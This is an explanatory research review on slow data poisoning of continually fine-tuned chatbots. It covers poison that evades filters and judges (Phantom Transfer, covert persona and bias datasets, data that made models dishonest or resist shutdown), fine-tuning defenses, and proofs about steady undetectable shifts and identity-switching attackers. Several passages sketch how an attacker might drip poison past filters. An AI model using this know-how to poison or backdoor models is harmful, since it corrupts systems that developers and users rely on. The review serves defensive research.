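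### Harmless to read, harmful together

Some datasets contain no example that a reviewer would object to. Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describes one in the introduction to a 2026 interview with the researcher Owain Evans. It consisted of innocuous facts about one person's tastes, such as his favorite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler, and after training it began to identify as him. Whether such data would pass a safety audit depends on what the auditor knows. Qureshi writes that it would have passed even a very thorough one, but in Draganov and colleagues' tests, a judge that knew what to look for caught every example in a Hitler dataset.

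This can happen without an attacker. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, the data turned out to have made the model more dishonest.

Ye and colleagues then ran an automated search that found 6,575 more such datasets, each with about 150 examples. They asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of eight behaviors each would cause. The participants were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviors. A person who reads examples one at a time, without a list of possible effects, would presumably do worse. The search used a small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, so an attacker might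 not need access to the target model. However, the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. In *DataShield* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a popular public dataset. On one set of dangerous requests, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 62%. With examples from Dolly, another public dataset, it reached 81%.

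Llama Guard did poorly at identifying which Dolly examples were safe to train on. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 examples Llama Guard ranked safest, the attack success rate was 67%, compared with an average of 37% for 1,000 examples chosen at random.

Deliberate attacks can exploit the same weakness. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of harmless questions and answers, none of which Llama Guard flagged. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the trained models' answers to dangerous requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after training on the new dataset and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

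The attack needed many examples from this dataset. When they made up 10% of a set of 1,000 training examples, the attack success rate was 11%. It reached 94% when they made up the whole set, and most of the increase came above a share of 70%. But when the researchers added up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 from the dataset, the rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture. These results suggest that the number of such examples may matter more than their share, although the type of ordinary data may also have mattered. If so, an attacker might succeed by submitting 20 per round for 50 rounds, which would deliver 1,000 in total, and Llama Guard would stop none of them. Nobody has tested whether the examples would still work when diluted anywhere near that much.

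In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built attacks entirely from unsuspicious examples. They conclude that any defense that tries to detect harmful examples individually is fundamentally limited.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a defender who knows exactly what to look for can do better. They used datasets that gave models a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They measured success by asking each model 50 questions about its favorite things and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

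The 11 defenses tested included a control that removed a random 10% of the data. The basic judge had to identify suspicious themes unaided. The informed judge was given the target, the method of attack, and examples of what the bias might look like. The informed word-frequency filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. Another defense paraphrased every answer, and another was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets. The remaining four were outlier detectors that compared numerical representations of the examples.

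These are the attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini after each defense:

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
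| Outlier detectors (lowest to highest of the four) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The informed judge removed 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The word-frequency filters did no better, and the basic filters flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data. In a separate test, a similar judge given a full description of a different covert attack removed all 1,035 of that attack's encoded examples and kept all the clean ones, so the informed judge's failure wasn't simply due to a lack of ability.

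Paraphrasing worked best, though it failed completely for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal, which seems too harsh for GPT-4.1 Mini, where it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. For the full-size GPT-4.1, it cut that rate less, from 80% to 60%. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the results, the researchers say they don't know what the poison is. The bias survived both paraphrasing and the removal of examples related to the target, so the poison isn't only in the wording or in those examples.

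The main weakness of this evidence for slow poisoning is the high dose. In the tests in the table, every example came from the poisoned source. Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number: 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues instead found that a near-constant number was enough. A commenter on the post suggested that the results differ because ordinary data can counteract a change in the model's general attitudes, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. Another commenter thought that tiny shares of poison in pretraining data would probably have a negligible effect.

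The researchers also acknowledge that they used only short answers and supervised fine-tuning, and that they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They did show that a backdoored version, with half the data poisoned, survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

In the illustration above, poison makes up 0.02% of each round, and no published test of Phantom Transfer has used a share nearly that small. So far, poison that filters can't find has mostly needed a large share of the data, and most poison that works in tiny shares has been easy to recognize. The simulated propaganda comments described earlier may be an exception, because they worked in tiny shares and promotional comments are common on the web.

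### Predicting what the data will do

Some newer filters estimate how an example will change the model, whatever its text looks like. The GradShield method gives each example x a harm score:

harm(x) = −Δ(x) · G

Δ(x) is the weight change that a training step on x would cause, and G is the direction in which the model's safety score rises fastest. The product is positive when the example pushes the weights away from safety.

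Hu and colleagues tested filters on 100 "identity-shift" examples, which are not openly harmful, mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. Without a defense, the attack success rate averaged 75% over five runs. Llama Guard reduced it to 53%, OpenAI's moderation tool to 29% and GradShield to 1%. Scoring the data takes about as long as one pass of training, so it adds roughly 25% to the training time of a typical four-pass job.

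GradShield would need changes before it could help against a slow attack. It first trains on all the data and filters only if the model then fails a safety test, so if the model passes in every round, the filter never runs. Hu and colleagues also exclude backdoors, because a safety test without the trigger can't measure them. And their method assumes that the model is well aligned before training, which may no longer be true after months of poisoning.

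DataShield scores an example by how far its answer shifts the model's internal activity toward complying with harmful requests. It was much better than Llama Guard at finding safe data. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranked safest, Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 2%, down from 13%. Filtering a larger dataset was less successful. When Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of the 10,000 Alpaca examples, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 62% to 33%, which was three times the original model's rate.

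Other methods assess a whole dataset at once, which could reveal effects that no single example shows. The simplest is to ask a language model. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted a side effect 86% of the time on the datasets that the machine learning researchers had read, compared with 63% for the researchers. Part of its lead came from often answering that the trained model would resist shutdown, which was true for two-thirds of the datasets. But it also identified the specific behavior each dataset was built to cause 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers.

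In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal responses to all the examples in a dataset. They add this average to the model's internal activity while it answers test questions, to imitate the effect of training. On datasets in which keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B's preference for Reagan would rise from 9% to 22%, but training raised it to 98%. The method also predicted a rise in the preference for New York City, which instead fell sharply. The researchers chose the most favorable setting for each prediction, which a developer who didn't know the target couldn't do.

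An auditor can also examine the data and the trained model together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that uses what it finds in the dataset to decide how to question the model. The agent detected several kinds of attack, including some that hid harmful content in ciphers. The researchers warn that new attacks may evade it.

All these whole-dataset methods would have trouble when poisoned examples are a tiny share of the data. In a round of 100,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones would contribute 0.02% of the average. Wang and colleagues tested their method only on datasets in which every example was biased, and left mixtures for future work.

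## Do fine-tuning defenses keep protecting a model over many rounds?

Poison that gets past a filter does no harm if training on it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Several kinds of defense aim for this by changing the training instead of the data. Researchers have mostly tested them on single fine-tuning jobs, with a far larger amount of harmful data than a slow attacker would add.

### Where a developer can intervene

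One option is to prepare the model before any untrusted data arrives. A method called Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to refuse dangerous requests, so that the refusals will survive similar disturbances later. In simplified form, such methods minimize

max L(θ + δ), over every δ up to a fixed size

Here θ is the model, δ is a disturbance to its weights or internal activity, and L is the loss on safe and helpful answers. Training reduces the worst loss that a disturbance of limited size could cause, but does nothing about larger disturbances.

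A developer can also penalize a model during fine-tuning for differing from a safe model, either in its weights or in its answers. Some methods instead remove the part of each update that would weaken safety.

The simplest approach is to mix safety examples, such as dangerous requests paired with refusals, into the new data. A variant called Lisa switches between safety data and new data every few steps and limits how far the weights move.

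The last option is to repair the model after fine-tuning, which can take little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples were enough to reverse the damage from fine-tuning on 100 benign ones. But *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a provider who detects damage may not know which examples caused it, or whether someone will fine-tune the model again. In continual learning, the model is always fine-tuned again. Repair also can't start until a test detects the damage, and a slow attacker tries to avoid detection.

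### Prepared models under a longer attack

A company that publishes a model's weights can protect the model only by preparing it before release, because it can't control what anyone does with the weights afterward. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens to models prepared this way when an attacker trains for longer.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses. Twelve try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior, and three try to make harmful training ruin its general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Each defense assumes a limited attack: some prepare for disturbances up to a fixed size, for example, and others for a short simulated attack. The researchers argue that with enough training any model will leave the region its defense was built for.

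They tested six of the defenses on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The attack fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes through the data, at three learning rates, which made 72 runs on defended models. A judge model then scored the answers to 1,000 new dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on how useful the answers would be to the person asking.

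All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, but the smallest increase was 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness was already rising in the first epoch.

The exceptions mostly involved a loss of capability, which Zloczower and colleagues measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. These results are from the highest learning rate:

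| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst, kept Zephyr safe at every learning rate. But it had already lowered Zephyr's capability by more than a third before the attack began, from 0.664 without the defense. On Qwen3, VAA limited the harm, but the final model did about as well as random guessing.

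The researchers ran each combination only once and used a single harmful dataset, but a rise in every run across four models is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Defenses that stay on during training

A provider that runs the training itself can apply a defense at every step. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, with refusals as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. It adapts six continual-learning methods to prevent this loss.

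The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). It stores safety prompts along with the original model's raw outputs, z, and minimizes

loss on new data + λ × (current outputs − z)²

Learning without forgetting (LwF) makes a similar comparison using the model's internal responses, but on the customer's data instead of trusted prompts.

The table shows attack success rates for LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Most of the examples were math problems, and up to 30% were harmful. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused when 10% of the data was harmful.

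| Method | No poison | 10% | 20% | 30% | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |

LwF looked like the best compromise until it collapsed at 20% poison, with no sign of trouble at 10%. DER and Lisa kept protecting the model, but they made it refuse far more harmless requests. DER needed little safety data. With 50 stored examples, the attack success rate at 10% poison was 3.5%.

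Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the defense according to the data. Their adaptive regularization minimizes

(1 − β) × loss on new data + β × distance from a reference model

The distance compares the two models' answers, and β rises with a risk score, s, between 0 and 1:

β = β(min) + (β(max) − β(min)) × s

The score comes from either a small classifier run on the model's internal activity or a language-model judge. Training mostly prevents the model from changing when the data looks dangerous, and lets it learn more freely when the data looks harmless.

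The researchers trained five models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to about 97%. With adaptive regularization, the final rate was between 2% and 9%, no more than 3.4 percentage points above each model's starting rate. With a penalty of constant strength, it was between 4% and 14%.

These results are compatible with the 72 failures because the defenses worked under different conditions. Zloczower and colleagues' attacker ran the training and had no reason to include a safety penalty, so any protection had to come from the released weights. In the other two studies, the provider applied the penalty at every step. Goel and colleagues also tested Vaccine, which acts only before fine-tuning, and their attack succeeded against it 86% to 89% of the time. Their attack was also shorter, with 6,000 presentations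 (300 examples over 20 epochs) compared with 27,000 (9,000 examples over three epochs) in Zloczower and colleagues' attack.

However, keeping a defense on isn't always enough. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that add safety examples during fine-tuning. With DeepAlign, the best of them, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose to 5% after five epochs on 100 harmful examples, 11% after ten and 26% after twenty. With Lisa it reached 56%, although Lisa had done well in Alssum and colleagues' three-epoch test with 10% poison. Lisa probably did worse here because the training was longer and all the data was harmful.

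Zhang and colleagues' method compares each update with the direction that would improve safety, estimated from a single refusal, and removes any part of the update that conflicts with it. After five epochs on harmful data, Llama's attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 1.5% at the start. The paper also proves a limit on how much the safety loss can rise, but one term in that limit grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so the guarantee weakens over hundreds of update rounds.

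### Trials over several rounds

A few studies have fine-tuned a model several times in a row, mostly on benign data. *SafeAnchor* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn, with about 5,000 examples in each. Its method identifies the directions in the weights that matter most for safety and largely prevents updates from changing the weights along them. It also runs a refusal test after each round and does extra safety training if the score falls more than 5% below the original. The table gives a combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

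| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor slowed the decline to about 2 points per round but didn't stop it. At that rate the score would fall below 60 after 16 rounds, which would take a little over three days at Cursor's fastest pace. The decline would probably be slower with real chatbot data, which changes less from round to round.

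*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 52% to 69% on Mistral-7B and from 6% to 34% on Llama-3-8B. The order mattered a great deal. When Llama was trained on the science questions first, its rate rose only to 10%, but when they came last, it finished at 48% on average.

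The researchers then mixed the same 500 safety examples into every round and compared two ways of using them. Training on prewritten answers reduced Mistral's attack success rate to 1%, but the model then refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 13%. Training the model to match the original model's outputs raised those refusals only to 18%, but left the attack success rate at 47%. Scores on the three tasks were nearly the same for both methods, so a developer who checked only those scores wouldn't have noticed the extra refusals.

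A defense can also choose which examples to learn from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* drops the examples that would change the weights most. After four tasks, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 6% of the time with this method, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper describes safety as a basin with sharp edges and suggests that many small updates might stay inside it. That seems plausible for updates in unrelated directions, but a slow attacker would keep pushing the model in the same direction.

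Only one of these trials included repeated attacks. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful training, each followed by safety training. The safety training worked well, but the model ended each round slightly less safe than the one before, and its general performance declined modestly. The paper suggests that the scores might level off with more rounds. Each attack used a large amount of undisguised harmful data, so the developer always knew when the model needed safety training.

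### Reapplying a defense when the model may already be poisoned

A provider that updates its own model can renew the protection in every round, which avoids the main weakness that Zloczower and colleagues identified. But choosing the reference model is difficult, because the previous checkpoint may already be poisoned.

In the earlier worked example, poison moved the model by 0.5 per round and harm began at a distance of 10. Suppose a penalty pulls the model halfway back to its reference each round, and benign data has no effect. If the reference is the previous checkpoint, the model still moves by 0.25 per round, so the penalty only delays the harm from round 20 to round 40. If the reference is the original model, the distance at the end of a round never exceeds 0.5, but the same pull would undo much of the useful learning. SafeAnchor uses both references. Its penalty compares the model's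 answers with those of the previous round's model, while its refusal test uses the original score.

A defense that uses a flawed model as its reference can preserve that model's flaws. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for Mistral, matching the original model's outputs preserved most of its willingness to answer dangerous requests. If a developer used a poisoned checkpoint as the reference, the defense would presumably preserve the poison too. Prewritten refusals avoid this problem because they don't depend on any checkpoint.

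Adaptive regularization has another weakness against slow poisoning, since its penalty becomes strong only when the data looks risky. Goel and colleagues also tested less openly harmful data, training models on 100 examples of an assistant that calls itself absolutely obedient. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their defense reduced the attack success rate from 23% with ordinary fine-tuning to 16%, a much smaller improvement than on openly harmful data. Poison that looked completely harmless might not strengthen the penalty at all.

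Defenses that make a model lose its abilities when it is trained on harmful data are a poor fit for a provider that repeatedly updates its own model. The ruined model would be the provider's product, so an attacker who only wanted to cause damage would have succeeded. These defenses make sense for published weights, where the ruined copy belongs to the attacker.

The small dose helps the provider. At five poisoned examples per round, an attacker would need 1,800 rounds, or about a year at Cursor's fastest pace, to deliver even the 9,000 examples in the first epoch of Zloczower and colleagues' attack. Goel and colleagues tested harmful data at shares as low as 1%, but ten poisoned examples in a round of a million make up only 0.001%. If 5% of that round were safety examples, those 50,000 examples would probably overwhelm ten meant to weaken refusals in general, but not poison that the safety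 examples don't contradict.

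## Against which slow attacks is no guarantee possible?

Only a proof can show that no defense would stop a given attack, or that a defense will hold against every attack of some kind, because an experiment tests only particular defenses and attacks. Researchers have proved both kinds of result for models far simpler than a chatbot. Which result holds depends heavily on how often the attacker strikes and whether the poison always pushes the model in the same direction.

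### Sorting attacks by what a defender can promise

Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan set out the most relevant theory in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their model learns from a series of tasks, each of which corresponds to an update round. In every round, training minimizes

loss on new data + ½ × H × (w − w(old))²

This generalizes the penalty on forgetting described earlier. Here w is the model's weights, w(old) is their values after the previous round, and H is the strength of the penalty, which can vary across weights and rounds.

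The defender wants the model to converge, meaning that its error approaches that of the best possible model as the rounds go by. Hu and Duan assume that clean data has the same distribution in every round, which makes the defender's job easier. They then classify attacks by three properties:

- **Frequency.** An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned rounds grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below some fixed number however long training lasts.
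- **Size.** Each poisoned round has a budget for how much the attacker can change the data. The attack is unbounded if this budget grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, and bounded if it grows more slowly or not at all.
- **Shift.** The changes may move the data's average in some direction, or they may only add noise around the same average.

| Poisoned rounds | Size of each attack | Shifts the average? | Result |
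|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| A limited number | Unbounded | Yes or no | The model converges |
| A fixed share | Bounded | No | The model converges |

Slow poisoning belongs in the top row because its doses are small and frequent, and steering a model toward a particular behavior requires pushing it consistently in that direction.

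### A steady shift looks like a change in the world

The proof for the top row uses a model that consists of a single number. Suppose the model estimates a quantity whose true value is 10, using one noisy measurement per round, and the attacker adds 0.5 to every measurement. If the penalty makes the model keep a share c of its old estimate, its average error e follows

e(t) = c × e(t − 1) + (1 − c) × 0.5

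This is the accumulation formula again, with a pull of 1 − c and a push of (1 − c) × 0.5. The penalty weakens both equally, so the error approaches 0.5 at any strength that still allows the model to learn. With c = 0.9, a model that starts at the correct value reaches about 10.44 after 20 rounds. With c = 0.99, it takes about 200 rounds to reach that value. A model that stopped learning would be unaffected by the poison, but it also could not correct an error in its starting value.

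A true value of 10 with an attacker's shift of 0.5 produces the same measurements as a true value of 10.5 with no attack. Hu and Duan conclude that the defender can't distinguish the poison from a legitimate change in the data. To tell the two apart, a developer would need information from outside the stream, such as a measurement that the attacker couldn't alter.

The theorem shows that for some problems, no method of this family can guarantee convergence, but it does not show that every attack succeeds. In the example, the error stops growing at 0.5. If harm began only at an error of 2, this attack would never cause any, even though the model never converges to the right answer.

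Researchers can sometimes prove a limit on the damage instead. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculated such limits for two simple tasks: estimating an average and sorting inputs into two classes with a linear model. Their attacker watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. But the attacker supplies only a fixed share of the stream on average and must choose from a restricted set, such as examples that an outlier filter would admit. The developer can then choose training settings that keep a weighted sum of ordinary error and worst-case damage low.

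The attacker's share of the data makes a large difference in problems like these. In the example above, every measurement was off by 0.5. If a round contained a million measurements and the attacker controlled ten, each of the ten would have to be off by 50,000 to shift the average as much. If a filter rejected anything more than 100 away from the true value, the attacker could shift the average by at most 0.001, no matter how many rounds the attack lasted. The top row of the table would still apply, because an error of 0.001 is not zero.

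Attacks that only add noise are less of a concern because noise of a fixed size averages out over many rounds. For this case, Hu and Duan designed a penalty that speeds up convergence by protecting the directions in which the model is most sensitive. To prevent convergence without a shift, the attacker has to keep increasing the noise, which would eventually make the poison conspicuous.

### Checking two updates against each other

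For attacks on a limited number of rounds, Hu and Duan propose a check they call task-to-task verification. It addresses a problem with alarms for large updates. A sudden large update may come from poisoned data, or from clean data correcting the effects of earlier poison.

The check combines two successive updates in a way that cancels out everything that happened before them. In the one-number example, its score simplifies to

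score = |u(t) − c × u(t − 1)| / (1 − c)

where u(t) is the change in the model in round t. This equals the difference between the estimate that round t's data would support by itself and the estimate that round t − 1's data would support.

Suppose old poison has moved the model to 12, two clean rounds both point to 10, and c is 0.9. The model moves by −0.2 and then by −0.18, and the score is 0, so the check correctly raises no alarm. If the second round's data pointed to 15 instead, the score would be 5. The developer can't tell from a high score which of the two rounds contains the poison, so they discard both updates and return to the checkpoint before them.

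With K poisoned rounds out of T, Hu and Duan prove that the final error is at most proportional to

K² / (ε × T)

where ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm at any point in the run. Ten poisoned rounds give K²/T = 1 in a run of 100 rounds and 0.1 in a run of 1,000, so clean rounds gradually dilute the damage. But if the attacker poisons a tenth of all rounds, K²/T rises from 1 to 10 over the same period. The promise therefore holds only for an attacker who eventually stops, or at least becomes steadily less active.

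The proof also assumes linear regression, an attacker who changes the answers in the data but not the inputs, and the same true relationship between inputs and answers in every round. Its alarm threshold is very high because it has to work for almost any kind of noise. In the one-number example, with 100 rounds and an accepted false-alarm probability of 5%, the score would have to exceed 63 standard deviations of a single measurement to trigger the alarm. Hu and Duan also derive a lower threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

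### Ten poisoned tasks out of 100

In their experiments, Hu and Duan used a simpler rule that raised an alarm when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 categories, into 100 tasks of 500 images each, and poisoned ten of them. For CIFAR-100, they used a pretrained network to turn each image into 768 numbers and trained only a final linear layer on them. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

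The check found all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, it kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, accuracy on CIFAR-100 looked fairly stable even during the attacks, so a developer who watched only accuracy could have missed them.

However, these attacks made large changes. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image in a poisoned task. The result shows that the check can pick out a few large shifts among clean rounds, but it is little evidence that the check could detect ten bad examples in a million.

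Discarding updates stops being practical when most rounds contain poison because, as Hu and Duan point out, a developer would end up throwing away the whole sequence. If poisoned rounds occur at random, 19% of successive pairs include at least one poisoned round when a tenth of rounds are poisoned, 75% when half are, and 99% when nine-tenths are.

A steady attack is also harder to detect, at least in the one-number example, because a shift that is the same in both rounds cancels out of the score, just as the model's old state does. Two rounds that both point to 10.5 produce a score of zero. The check could catch only the start of the attack, and an attacker could hide that by introducing the shift gradually.

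Hu and Duan also tested replay, storing five images per category for CIFAR-100 and ten for CIFAR-10. When the attacker poisoned ten tasks with large shifts, replay did better than an ordinary penalty on forgetting, because the clean stored images kept the model from moving all the way toward the poison. But when the attacker added noise to every CIFAR-100 task, replay did significantly worse than the penalty methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to the replay method's lack of a penalty, which let the noise move the model more freely. The stored images may also have been poisoned, since they came from the same tasks.

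The experiments covered rare attacks with a shift and constant attacks without a shift. They did not test a shift in every round, which a slow attacker would use.

### When the developer knows who sent what

In Hu and Duan's setting, the defender sees only the data in each round. A developer who also knows who sent each item can look for people whose contributions keep pushing in the same direction.

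This knowledge is essential in the distributed training that Karimireddy and colleagues studied, where attackers hide small pushes among the contributors' proposed changes to the weights. The researchers proved that some problems defeat any rule for combining proposals that would give the same result if someone shuffled the contributors' names in every round. Medians and most other popular rules have this weakness, because they use one round at a time and have no need for names. Their error stays at or above a level on the order of

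δ × σ² / μ

however many rounds there are. Here δ is the share of hostile contributors, σ² is the variance of honest proposals, and μ measures how strongly honest proposals pull the model back toward the right answer.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same without names. For illustration, take 1,000 contributors and a model that is again a single number, with σ² and μ both equal to 1:

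- **Everyone is honest.** Each contributor has a 1% chance per round of proposing a push of 10, so about ten people do. These pushes are genuine information, and the right answer is 0.1.
- **Sixty contributors are hostile.** Honest contributors never propose the push, and the right answer is 0. The hostile ones take turns, so that about ten of them propose it in each round.

A rule that ignores names can't tell these situations apart, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them, and further rounds won't help. If the pull toward the right answer were a tenth as strong, the gap between the two right answers would grow from 0.1 to 1.

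Knowing who made each push resolves the ambiguity. After 100 rounds, there have been about 1,000 pushes in either case, but that is about one per contributor if everyone is honest and about 17 each if sixty people made them all.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, called worker momentum, doesn't require a list of suspects. Each contributor sends a running average of its proposals instead of only the latest one:

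new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest proposal

With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. Suppose honest proposals have a standard deviation of 1 and a hostile contributor always pushes by 0.5 in the same direction. In a single round, the push is well within the normal variation. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces the honest standard deviation to about 0.1 but leaves the push at 0.5, about five standard deviations from the honest average. An attacker can send a false average, but it will stand out unless it is close to the honest ones.

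When the server combines these averages using a suitable robust rule, the bound on the error falls toward zero over successive rounds. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, of whom 5 were hostile in most attacks and 11 in one. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. The best rule limited how far any contributor could pull the result away from the previous round's.

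Defenses that ignore unusual contributions can also harm a model when there is no attack. In another test, half of the handwritten digits in a dataset were the same digit, a quarter were a second digit, and the others were progressively rarer. Median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy because they learned the two most common digits and ignored the rest. A chatbot with this kind of defense might similarly stop learning from people with uncommon jobs or languages.

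### Attackers who change identity

Momentum works only if the hostile contributors stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group can be hostile in each round, their lower bound applies to every possible method. They suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification.

Momentum can fail as a defence even if the hostile contributor changes only occasionally. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) describes an attack with three contributors, only one of them hostile at a time. The attacker moves to the next contributor after a third of the averaging period. The contributor it leaves becomes honest again, but its average still contains old poison, and the attacker returns before the effect has worn off. Once the attack is under way, every contributor's average always contains at least 48% of the attacker's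 push, so a robust rule has no clean average to use. In a small simulation of 3,000 rounds with an averaging period of about 100, 90 switches were enough to keep the model away from the right answer. Stronger pushes left it further away.

Dorfman and colleagues' alternative, DynaBRO, depends much less on history. In a few randomly chosen rounds, contributors process many more examples than usual, and the server uses these larger samples to correct the attackers' influence. The server ignores any correction that is suspiciously large. DynaBRO can tolerate changes in the attackers' identities in a number of rounds on the order of the square root of the total, perhaps 100 out of 10,000. Beyond that, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of these rounds.

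One experiment on handwritten digits compared a simplified version of the new method with momentum, with 8 of 17 contributors hostile at any given time. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set of attackers changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, which averages over about 10 rounds, it still worked when the set changed every 20 rounds. The new method remained stable even when the set changed every 5 rounds. A longer memory makes smaller manipulations detectable, but it also gives an attacker more time to exploit a good reputation or damage an honest contributor's.

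Chance can have a similar effect when contributors come and go. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, point out that a small probability of having too many hostile participants in one round becomes a large one over many rounds. If the probability is 0.1% per round, there is an 83% chance of at least one such round in 1,750, which is about a year at Cursor's fastest pace. They add that the guarantee doesn't hold for such a round, but the model isn't necessarily harmed.

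### What separates these models from a chatbot

In the results on distributed training, attackers can send any change to the weights, whereas a chatbot user can only supply text and ratings, from which the developer calculates the changes. It isn't clear how much this limits an attacker. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that poisoned data can reproduce any attack on the weight changes in certain systems that train a personalized model for each user. But *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that attackers who send arbitrary changes worsen performance on new data more than attackers who only poison data.

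The guarantees for both momentum and DynaBRO also assume that honest contributors draw on the same kind of data, so that their differences average out. But chatbot users differ in lasting ways. Someone who writes only in Icelandic, or works only on tax law, will push the model in a consistent direction for years. Averaging over a long period would make that person stand out as clearly as an attacker.

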